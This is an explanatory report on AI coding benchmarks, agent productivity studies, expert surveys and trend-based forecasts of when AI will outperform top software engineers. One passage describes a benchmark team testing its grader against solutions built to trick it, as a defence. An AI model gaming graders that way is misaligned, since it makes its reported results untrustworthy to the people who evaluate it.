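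OpenAI withdrew its support in February 2026 after auditing 138 of those tasks, the ones that models often failed. It found that at least 82 of them (59.4%), or about 16% of the whole set, had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. For instance, a test might require a function name that the report never mentions, so an agent that fixed the fault under another name would fail. The codebases are public, including the original fixes, and OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

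Faulty tests make models look worse than they are, while memorised answers make them look better. Once most models solve nearly every solvable task, a gain of two points may only mean that the new model has memorised more answers. OpenAI later also withdrew its support for SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor.

Passing the tests isn't enough to get code accepted. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a brief news summary, reports that human project maintainers rejected half of the solutions that passed SWE-bench's tests because of poor code quality or broken conventions. If that figure is right, a system that scores 80% on SWE-bench would produce acceptable code for about 40% of the tasks.

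In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried to build this kind of refusal into the scoring. Practising engineers wrote 100 change requests for 87 open-source projects in 11 programming languages. The typical request is 148 words long, but the typical reference solution changes 471 lines, so the agent has to work out much of the task from the code. A solution can earn partial credit, but it must meet certain conditions, modelled on what a maintainer would refuse to merge.

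The team also checked the grader. The reference solution had to score full marks, and both the untouched code and a change with no effect had to score zero. For nearly half of the tasks, the team added other solutions, including lazy ones, ones meant to trick the grader, and correct ones that took a different approach. The grader had to classify each one properly. This deals with the main fault OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. But the team chose the final tasks because they were hard for current models, so a low score on this benchmark doesn't show how often a model succeeds at everyday work.

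### Agents at work

AI developers have begun to publish how well their agents do on real assignments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) covers tasks that the company's researchers gave to agents. In October, agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks of two to four hours without human help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

Success rates vary widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor a training run, 35% of those to launch one, and 25% of those to write inference and serving systems, the software that runs finished models. The agents come from OpenAI, whose system solved every problem in the AtCoder algorithm final. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that appears complete can still contain mistakes that take people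 substantial effort to correct.

A logistic curve through OpenAI's two October figures, assuming the tasks are three and six hours long, gives a 50% success rate on tasks of about 2 hours 20 minutes and 80% on tasks of about 17 minutes. Naam, who used more detailed data and raised the success rates to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, puts the task length at 80% success at 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. He calculates that estimates based on benchmark scores are 33 times as long as his OpenAI figure, which would make them about nine hours.

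Part of this gap comes from how OpenAI and METR measure time. If OpenAI's hours are those of researchers who know the code, and such researchers work up to ten times as fast as METR's newcomers, that could explain a factor of ten. Messier work and less clear instructions would then explain the remaining factor of about three. Nobody has measured this split, and ten is the top of the range, so messy work may explain considerably more of the gap.

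OpenAI's success rates also depend on which tasks researchers delegate, and the company concedes that a change in those tasks may explain some of the improvement since March. Researchers may have learned which tasks suit an agent, which would exaggerate the improvement, or started to delegate harder ones, which would hide some of it. Even so, the success rate on longer tasks more than doubled in seven months, so the low rate in October is a poor guide to the rate a year later.

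Maintenance is harder to study because the consequences take time to appear. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) tracked 37,623 pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) from five commercial agents and comparable human contributors. It followed each one through review and, if the project accepted it, for another 90 days. Taken together, the agents introduced fewer security smells (code patterns that often signal a vulnerability) than people did. No agent's code needed more maintenance per line than human code. Projects reversed changes by OpenAI's Codex half as often as changes by people, but those by another agent, Devin, 1.3 times as often.

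These results are good evidence against the common suspicion that agents leave messy code. They are weaker evidence that agents can maintain a system, because people decided which changes to request and accept, and a bad design can take years to cause problems. For example, an agent could add the same workaround in 40 places without causing trouble in the first 90 days.

Porting a program to another language is a large job that suits AI systems better. A prominent example is Jarred Sumner's port of Bun, his widely used program for running JavaScript, to Rust. The existing version defines what the new one must do, and tests can compare the two, which removes most of the difficulty of working out requirements. The MirrorCode tasks also have this advantage, but in a port the old source code is available to read.

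### Whether programmers get more done

An agent's success rate doesn't show whether it saves time, because people also have to explain tasks, wait and check the results. The clearest way to find out is a randomised trial, and METR ran one in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects that they had contributed to for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid the use of AI.

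The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. Before the trial they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. The result applies to early-2025 tools and to developers who knew their code unusually well, which left the AI less to contribute. The finding that they misjudged their own speed will probably last longer than the slowdown result.

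METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported the results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out zero effect. METR considers both unreliable because many developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. AI presumably helps most with those tasks, so the true saving was probably larger.

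The benefit of AI agents depends on the field. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) reports a small industrial test from October 2026 in which robotics developers spent two days on programming tasks, some with an agent and some without. They completed 4 of 21 tasks with the agent and 14 of 21 without it. On the second day, the only task completed with the agent was by the developer with the most AI experience. The researchers infer that experience with AI matters at least as much as experience with robots, but one completed task is too little to establish that. The overall gap is large, and it fits the idea that agents struggle when success depends on a physical machine rather than a quick software test.

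Larger studies have followed programmers in their normal work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, in research published in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of new software by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads. At the top of that range, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before.

This is roughly what one would expect if writing code was only part of the work. If it takes up 30% of a project's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the project needs 73% of its former time, which makes it about 1.4 times as fast. Even if writing code took no time, the project could be at most 1.43 times as fast unless the other 70% of the work sped up too. Programmers may also be using the extra code for things that matter less, such as internal tools and small clean-ups, or the releases may follow later. The figures don't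 distinguish between these explanations, though the flat downloads are evidence against users already getting much more.

Programmers' own reports are far more optimistic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic employees with access to its most capable internal model rated themselves around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, with Claude Mythos 5, they had put the figure at about six. METR, which examined the company's data, called these answers very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Employees gave them with little thought in informal polls, and one person's productivity gain isn't the same as the company's. METR's assessment seems right, given how badly the developers in its first trial judged a much smaller effect.

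### How much of the code AI writes

Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The volume of code is still growing exponentially, according to the newsletter thezvi, and to handle it Anthropic has built its own replacement for GitHub, the standard service for storing and reviewing code.

The share of code written by AI can be much larger than the share of programmers' work that AI has taken over. If a team writes 10,000 lines a month by hand and then starts using an agent that adds 40,000, AI writes 80% of the team's code, but the people write as much as before. In another team, the engineers might spend the day specifying and reviewing code that agents write. AI's share of the code would be close to 100%, and the team might still need every one of its engineers.

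The share also doesn't measure whether the code was worth having. An agent may add 2,000 lines to solve a problem that a careful engineer could solve by deleting 500. In an earlier post from September, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI said its researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments, but it expected overall progress to lag behind those measures because research has many other bottlenecks. People still set the priorities and decided which systems to release.

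The 80% figure establishes that a leading AI company trusts the model enough to use its code on a large scale. It is much weaker evidence that the company could manage without its engineers, which the Automated Coder milestone requires.

### Comparisons with top engineers

No published study appears to compare AI agents with top software engineers across ordinary professional work. METR timed competent professionals, the MirrorCode comparison relied on an estimate, and the field studies compare programmers with and without AI.

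The closest paper is *Humans vs. Machines* (October 2026), which covers reverse engineering, or finding out what a program does without its source code. On two programs, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 each understood the code about as well as the strongest human experts, scoring within one point of them on the researchers' marking scheme. They were also 4.2 to 7.2 times as fast as the high-performing humans. Many other agents did poorly, especially those that used small models. Two programs is a very small sample, and reverse engineering has a definite answer, so the result is better evidence about understanding unfamiliar code than about designing or maintaining it.

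METR also compared AI models with people, using a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and estimated that each further 1% improvement took people about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Six AI models then tried to improve a recent record, each with a budget of up to $10,000. Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise.

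From these results METR calculated an expenditure horizon, the budget above which people achieve a larger improvement than an AI for the same money. The horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, so even the best of these agents was the better choice only for small improvements. The competition's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable in principle, though many were not very original. The cost of human work is a rough estimate, and stronger models have appeared since. But this test is more demanding than most benchmarks, because the contributors had already found most of the easy improvements and the agents had to beat specialists in their own field.

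In an OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather have the company's newest internal model than a mid-career engineer equipped with a model from 2024, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The researchers work for the company that makes the model, and the choice was hypothetical. Nobody seems to have asked them to choose between the model and the best engineer they know, rather than a mid-career one.

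## Asking experts for dates, and how earlier dates turned out

Nobody has measured AI systems against the best software engineers across ordinary work, so any date for AI overtaking them depends on judgement or on extending a trend. The best-known surveys of AI researchers' judgement come from AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads. It has run four since 2016, with questions that have included several programming tasks.

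### Who answers the AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts emails its survey to researchers who recently published at leading AI conferences. It drew them from NeurIPS and ICML in 2016 and 2022, and later added three more conferences and a journal. It mainly asks about high-level machine intelligence, the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It also asks separately when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both questions are about what will be feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

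| Survey | Replies | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 (21%) | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 (17%) | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2,052 (10%), of which 1,580 used | 2042 | 2098 |

The first three pairs of dates come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). AI Impacts published the fourth survey in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports its dates. Its respondents had answered more than 18 months before publication, so they had not seen an AI system win a contest against the world's best programmers, or an agent rebuild a 16,000-line toolkit.

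Low response rates matter if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. Grace and colleagues found that most groups replied at similar rates in 2023, and only 7.6% of respondents had thought extensively about when AI would surpass people, so enthusiasts don't seem to have dominated the sample. They were more prominent in the 2012–2013 survey reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). According to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), 72 of that survey's 170 respondents came from a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work. Only 29 were among the 100 most cited authors in AI.

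That survey's median date was around 2040 to 2050. In 2024, researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey gave roughly the same date for a harder milestone. Müller and Bostrom had asked about a machine that could carry out most human professions as well as a typical person. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) explains that AI Impacts raised the bar in 2016 by requiring machines to be both better and cheaper than people at every task.

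The newer surveys probably underrepresent researchers at leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts draws on. These researchers use models before anyone else does, and the heads of their companies expect much earlier dates than the surveys give. Including more of these researchers would probably make the pooled date earlier, though nobody knows by how much.

### How many answers become one date

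AI Impacts asks for dates in two ways. Half of the respondents receive three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and say how many years it will take for the milestone to become that likely. The other half receive three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and give a probability for each. In principle the wording shouldn't matter, because someone who sees a 50% chance of reaching the milestone within 20 years should answer "20 years" to the first version and "50%" to the second.

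The wording of the question changes the answer substantially. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the individual answers from 2023. Respondents asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence gave a median answer of 20 years. Those asked for the chance within a given number of years gave a median of 30% for 20 years and 50% for 40 years. After pooling the answers, Grace and colleagues got 17 years from the first wording and 34 from the second, and their published date of 2047 combines the two.

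This is a framing effect, a change in people's answers caused by the wording of a question. AI Impacts found the same pattern in 2016 and 2022, so it isn't a fluke of one sample. Respondents may take the dates offered as a hint about what a reasonable answer is. A researcher with a firm view about 2043 wouldn't change it because of the wording, so many respondents can't have had a firm view.

To combine the two halves, AI Impacts turns each person's three answers into a curve that gives a probability for every year. It uses the gamma distribution, which has only two adjustable parameters and so usually can't match all three answers exactly. In one bad case, a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. When Adamczewski used curves that pass through all three points, the pooled result hardly changed.

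AI Impacts then averages everyone's probabilities for each year, and the headline date is the year when that average reaches 50%. Averaging the dates themselves would not work because a few people entered enormous numbers. For a 50% chance of automating all occupations, the median answer was 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000 years.

Even when experts give probabilities, the result depends on whether their answers are combined with a mean or a median. Suppose three researchers give 2%, 10% and 90% for 2040. The mean is 34% and the median is 10%. If they give 20%, 85% and 99% for 2080, the mean is 68% and the median is 85%. The median is lower than the mean for early years and higher for later ones, a pattern Adamczewski saw in every question he plotted. He preferred the median but had very little confidence that it was the better choice.

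A pooled curve can also describe a view that hardly anyone holds. Adamczewski found that one large group of respondents put the chance of automating all occupations by 2080 or 2100 near 0%, and another put it near 100%. Their average falls somewhere in the middle.

### All tasks and all occupations

The dates in the last two columns of the table were 69 years apart in 2023 and 56 years apart in 2024, which is the oddest result in these surveys. They should be close together, because an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can presumably do every occupation.

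Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers differ. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. That may have reminded them of the parts of real jobs that are hard to automate. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but it is hard to see how that could account for a gap of half a century.

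Adamczewski treats the two questions as two wordings of the same question and pools the answers. His combined 2023 forecast gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The researchers disagreed widely, with the middle half of their estimates for 2048 ranging from 1% to 60%. He also found that the earlier date, for all tasks, had received far more publicity than the later one.

The gap is larger than any change between one survey and the next, so the move from 2047 to 2042 is weak evidence about the actual date. The direction of change is better supported, because respondents gave earlier dates for both questions in 2023 than in 2022, and earlier dates again in 2024.

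### The programming milestones

The surveys also ask about narrower tasks, which are easier to check. A task counts as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it in less than a year if it chose to. The 2023 survey covered 39 tasks, five of them related to programming. Each respondent considered four tasks, which gave about 250 estimates per task.

| Task | Date of a 50% chance | Position in late 2026 |
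|---|---|---|
| Write simple Python code from a specification and examples | About 2024 (2016 survey) | Met by 2022 |
| Build a payment-processing website from scratch | By 2028 (2023 survey) | Almost certainly met |
| Fine-tune an open-source language model unaided | By 2028 (2023 survey) | Almost certainly met |
| Find and patch a security flaw | Within roughly 15 years (2023 survey) | Met by 2025 |
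| Replicate a machine learning paper | Within roughly 15 years (2023 survey) | Unclear |

In 2022 AlphaCode solved contest problems much harder than the simple algorithms in the first task, so the 2016 respondents' date was at least two years too late. There seems to be no formal test of building the payment website, but that is a smaller job than rebuilding the toolkit, which Claude Opus 4.7 did. Opus 4.8 sped up the training of a small model that specialists had already optimised, which is harder than fine-tuning a model. The clearest evidence on security flaws comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that the American defence research agency DARPA concluded in August 2025. The finalists' systems found real vulnerabilities in open-source software and wrote patches for some of them.

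Replicating a paper is harder to judge because papers vary. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that some research staff at leading AI companies now delegate all their coding to AI, but also that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete. Replication often involves this kind of debugging.

The researchers' dates for programming have so far been too late or are on course to be. The researchers did not always expect quick progress. For 15 of 18 tasks from the 2016 survey, respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates than before, even as their date for high-level machine intelligence came closer. Between 2022 and 2023, the average date for a task moved a year earlier. Because 14 months had passed, the expected wait fell by a little over two years.

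### The LEAP panel and Metaculus

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which every month surveys AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers. It also surveys superforecasters (people with very good records in past forecasting contests) and members of the public. Because many of the same people answer repeatedly, a change in the results is less likely to come from a change in who replied.

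The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a forecasting round from April and May 2026. The round defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks. Running the system could cost at most five times as much as the human labour. A system could outperform every programmer and still not qualify because it fell short of this standard in law, so the forecast date for AGI should be later than a date for programming alone.

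The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. It is tempting to read 2050 as the date by which experts see an even chance of AGI, but that leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't arrive this century. If F(t) is the chance of arrival by year t, assuming arrival before 2100, the overall chance is

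P(AGI by t) = 0.80 × F(t)

The overall chance by 2050 is 0.80 × 50%, or 40%. For it to reach 50%, F(t) must be 50% ÷ 0.80, or 62.5%. This is halfway between the 50% that experts gave for 2050 and the 75% they gave for 2065, so linear interpolation gives a date of about 2057. The date is approximate because the expert with the median probability may not be the one with the median date. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047, so the date when their overall chance reaches 50% would also be later than the one usually quoted.

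LEAP also asked about AGI indirectly, by asking whether more than half of the panel would agree that it exists. This gives the question a clear answer even if people argue about definitions, but such questions are easy to misreport. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), summarising LEAP's first results, says that the average expert sees a 23% chance of the "rapid" progress scenario by 2030. According to the corrected wording in a discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert expected 23% of the panel to say that the world most resembled that scenario. These claims differ because if every panellist were sure that 23% would choose the scenario, they would all be sure that most of the panel would not.

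Metaculus is a website that combines volunteers' forecasts. According to Grace and colleagues, its median date for AGI was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025. In July 2026, its list of AGI questions showed October 2032 for the "first general AI system", from about 1,900 forecasters, and August 2028 for a "weakly general" one. The first question is stricter and requires a system to assemble a complicated model car from instructions, among other things. Its programming requirement is far easier than the AtCoder finals, so the remaining years are mostly for meeting the other requirements.

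These dates may differ more because of definitions than because of opinions. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a poll of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews in early October. The poll defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. By that definition, 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. The median date was therefore around 2030, more than 25 years before LEAP's overall date.

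The poll was small, and its answers were not entirely consistent. 23 people said AGI already exists, but only 20 said current methods are enough to reach it, so at least three gave the first answer without the second.

### Predictions that were too early

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 1985 they could do very little of it. In a 1960 essay on whether machines would manage companies, he had also argued that programming was more likely to die out as an occupation than to become all-powerful, because computers would increasingly program themselves.

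Others expected this both before and after him. In a preliminary report in 1954, IBM said its programming language Fortran should virtually eliminate coding and debugging. In 1981 a British company sold a program generator called The Last One, because nobody was supposed to need to buy another program after it. The consultant James Martin published a book called *Application Development Without Programmers* at about the same time. The number of programmers rose for decades afterwards.

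This record is a good reason to doubt announcements that companies will soon need no programmers, but it has less bearing on whether machines can program better than people. People using compilers still had to say exactly what a program should do, and cheaper programming made more programs worth writing. A language model can start from a much vaguer description, so it may not be limited by the need for an exact one.

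Simon was also not typical of his field. In a 1973 survey by Donald Michie, most respondents thought that something like human-level machine intelligence was at least 50 years away, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). That meant 2023 at the earliest, so their caution was justified. People repeat bold predictions, and judging a field by them makes its members look more reckless than they were.

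In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI made from 1950 onwards. More than a third, regardless of when they were made, put it 15 to 25 years in the future. A prediction that is always about 20 years away conveys little information, and most people will have forgotten it when the date comes.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular suspicion, sometimes called the Maes–Garreau law, that people predict AI will arrive just in time for them to benefit from it. Under this law, a 40-year-old who expects to live to 80 would predict AI in slightly less than 40 years. They compared each prediction with the person's life expectancy and found that the predicted dates did not cluster just before people's expected deaths. Many people did predict AI within their own lifetimes, but this doesn't require wishful thinking,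 since a 40-year-old who predicts AI in 20 years can expect to be alive then.

Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, is less secure. Grace pointed out in 2016 that this comparison came from a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala both agreed. BreezyScroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction* cites research from 2012, apparently theirs, for the claim that experts had predicted AI no better than the public. Even without the error, similar dates for an event that hasn't happened wouldn't show that the two groups are equally accurate.

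The AI Impacts forecasts don't fit the pattern of always being 20 years away. The expected wait for high-level machine intelligence fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years in 2024, so respondents were reacting to something. But 18 years is within the range that Armstrong and Sotala found suspicious.

### What executives said in 2025

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. The first deadline was September 2025. The best evidence on the outcome comes from his own company. Claude's share of merged code there was just over 80% in May 2026 and above 90% by November, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026).

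If the share passed 90% between those two dates, Amodei's first forecast came true at Anthropic roughly 8 to 14 months late. Other companies were presumably later, because few rely on AI as heavily. His second forecast, "essentially all", had not come true by March 2026. Both forecasts were clear misses, but the share had been tiny at the start of 2025, and somebody who dismissed the forecast as absurd would have been further from the truth than Amodei.

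Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in February 2025 that an internal model ranked around 50th among the world's competitive programmers and might be first by the end of the year. Whether that happened on time depends on which contest counts. OpenAI's system beat every human team at the 2025 ICPC finals, but OpenAI didn't win the AtCoder finals, the harder test, until July 2026, about seven months after Altman's date.

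Both men run companies that benefit when investors and customers expect rapid progress, which is a reason to suspect that their dates are too early. They also know about models that outsiders haven't seen. In these two cases their dates were too early by months to about a year, far less than Simon's record would have suggested. It would be unwise to assume the same margin for their predictions of human-level AI, which according to Wladawsky-Berger range from 2026 to 2029, because forecasting next year's version of an existing product is much easier than forecasting a system that has to do everything.

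### Predictions that were too late

Sceptics have also made predictions that can now be checked. In the late 1970s the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote that machines which people could program in ordinary language would be as difficult to use as to make. They took more than 40 years to make, but millions of people now use them. His underlying point, that ordinary language is too imprecise to specify a program, still applies when an agent builds the wrong thing.

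Marcus published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022. Since then, the tasks AI systems can complete have grown from ones that take people seconds to ones that take days. His complaint that these systems are unreliable has held up much better than the title's claim that progress was stalling.

The LEAP panel's forecasts are easier to check because they were recorded as numbers in advance. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon on METR's chart was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute asked what it would be at the end of the year, and the median answers were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours.

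Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months means doubling about every seven months, which matches METR's long-run trend rather than the faster recent one. The experts seem to have extended the older trend or expected the recent acceleration to fade. GPT-6 Astra's figure isn't strictly comparable, but if the ratio of its 80% horizon to its 50% horizon is the same as Claude Opus 4.5's, its 80% horizon is about 3.7 hours. With Mythos Preview's ratio, it could be nearly 8 hours.

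The panel also forecast when an 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The median expert gave an even chance by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the public by 2037. Going from 3 hours 6 minutes to eight hours takes 1.4 doublings. Even at the old pace of 196 days per doubling, that would take about nine months, until early 2027. The expert median would be right only if progress on this measure slowed a great deal.

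### What expertise in AI adds

People who work on AI know which results are solid, which demonstrations depend on a trick, and what laboratories will try next. This helps them answer questions about the near future and judge whether a system has met a milestone. On the eight-hour question, the experts' answer was seven years closer than the public's to the date the trend implies.

Expertise helps less in estimating the probability of an event decades away. AI researchers rarely find out whether their long-range forecasts were right, so they have little chance to learn from their mistakes. The outcome also depends on investment, regulation and the supply of computer chips. Grace and colleagues say that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting. They take the framing effects and the wide disagreement as signs that these experts are not accurate forecasters across the range of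 questions.

Averaging many answers can cancel out individual errors, but only if some are too high and others too low. If 2,000 people all underestimate how fast investment will grow, their average will underestimate it too. This seems to have happened with the LEAP answers for the end of 2026, where three groups with very different knowledge gave almost the same figure and all three were too cautious. When people can see the latest value on a chart, they may extend it at a familiar pace, and knowing how the models work does little to change this.

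Experts' forecasts can also move in the wrong direction. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that re-questioned people who had answered AI Impacts' survey in 2016. Their pooled date for machines matching people had moved from 2062 to 2076, while a new sample of researchers gave 2060. ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and within a year the comparable date was 2047. Nobody knows yet which date is right, but human-level AI probably did not become 14 years more distant between 2016 and 2019.

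Superforecasters are the obvious alternative to experts, since they have shown they can give sensible probabilities on questions outside their own field. On the eight-hour question, their date was two years earlier than the experts' and closer to METR's trend. Over the nine months to spring 2026, they also raised their average rating of AI's impact by 2040 more than experts did, by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale against 0.20. Some of this was catching up, because they had started from a lower rating. Their records come mostly from questions settled within a year or two, and no one has a record of predicting, decades ahead, when a machine will surpass people at everything.

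## Forecasts built from trends in coding ability

Instead of asking experts for a date, a forecaster can measure something that improves steadily and calculate when it will reach a chosen level. The calculation needs a current value, a growth rate and a threshold. If the quantity doubles every *d* months, the wait is

t = d × log₂(threshold ÷ current value)

A quantity that doubles every six months takes three doublings, or a year and a half, to grow eightfold. The arithmetic is easy, but the forecaster has to choose the threshold and assume that the growth rate will hold until the quantity reaches it.

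In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project forecast the Automated Coder using three quantities, which it calls anchors: METR's time horizon, coding uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work), and the revenue of the leading AI developer.

The full model also tracks effective compute, which combines the computing power used to train an AI with the efficiency of the training methods. Each anchor determines how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. A simulation of the leading company's hardware, staff and research then estimates when the company will reach that amount. In the simulation, AI speeds up research, so progress accelerates as the milestone gets closer.

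### Time horizon and revenue as anchors

The time horizon is the best measured of the three, but nobody knows how long a horizon an AI would need to qualify as an Automated Coder. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo cut his median estimate of the required 80% horizon from three years to one in April 2026 because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Lifland's estimate in the December 2025 version of the model was 125 years.

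If doubling times stay constant, this disagreement puts the two forecasts only about three years apart, even though one threshold is 125 times as high as the other. Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, had an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 9.3 doublings away. At Kokotajlo's estimate of four months per doubling, that takes 37 months, until about May 2029. Lifland's 125 years is 16.3 doublings away, which at his estimate of 4.5 months each takes until about May 2032.

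A threshold also means little unless the forecaster specifies the tasks. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times as long on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check as on METR's tasks, and a third to a half as long on typical internal tasks at AI companies as on METR's. He writes in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that he had expected the first gap to be a factor of about 4, not 20. The same model's horizon can therefore vary by a factor of 40 to 60 depending on the tasks. That is more than five doublings, or about two years of progress at four months per doubling.

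The revenue anchor relates the leading developer's annualised revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score from Epoch AI that puts many benchmarks on one scale. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points so far, and the index rises by about 15 points a year. The forecasters expect revenue growth to slow, and assume a current rate of fivefold to sevenfold a year. If a company earning $50 billion a year had to reach $500 billion, it would take 17 months at the lower rate and 14 at the higher one.

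An advantage of this anchor is that customers' payments are harder to inflate than survey answers. But revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers instead of doing research. The threshold is a guess about what a company with an Automated Coder would earn, and it can't be checked because no such company exists.

### The coding uplift calculation

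The forecasters give coding uplift the most weight because its threshold is easier to estimate. An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so the model assumes that the gain above that level, uplift minus 1, grows exponentially:

u(t) = 1 + (u₀ − 1) × 2^(t/d)

Here u₀ is the present uplift and d is the doubling time of the gain. Kokotajlo's median values in August were a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20x for an Automated Coder. The gain must grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each, that is about 21 months, which leads to May 2028, the same date given by the simple calculator by Lifland and colleagues.

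The result depends heavily on some inputs and hardly at all on others. Each row below shows the result of changing one of Kokotajlo's values, with time counted from mid-August 2026.

| Change | Doublings needed | Wait | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Present uplift of 4x | 2.7 | 13 months | September 2027 |
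| Present uplift of 1.04x | 8.9 | 44 months | Spring 2030 |
| Threshold of 32x | 5.0 | 25 months | September 2028 |

The full model puts the median threshold at 32x. Kokotajlo lowered it to 20x because the model does not account for the fact that AI can do coding tasks less efficiently than people, but this brings the forecast forward by only about four months. The estimate of present uplift matters far more, since the difference between 1.04x and 4x changes the forecast by more than two and a half years. Both figures come from evidence that Kokotajlo considered.

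The low figure comes from the new recruits in METR's February 2026 experiment. Kokotajlo regards it as roughly a lower bound because developers held back some tasks. The high figure is the geometric mean of answers to an April survey of Anthropic staff. Greenblatt had privately estimated 1.7x for AI research overall, and the uplift for coding alone is presumably higher. Kokotajlo's 2x is a judgement between these figures.

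Most of the evidence for the doubling time also comes from staff surveys. Anthropic's employees reported an uplift of 1.25x with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and 4x with Mythos Preview about seven months later. The gain above 1x therefore rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Mythos Preview was better than Anthropic's usual trend, and correcting for that lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly out of respect for Lifland's and Greenblatt's sense that progress was slower.

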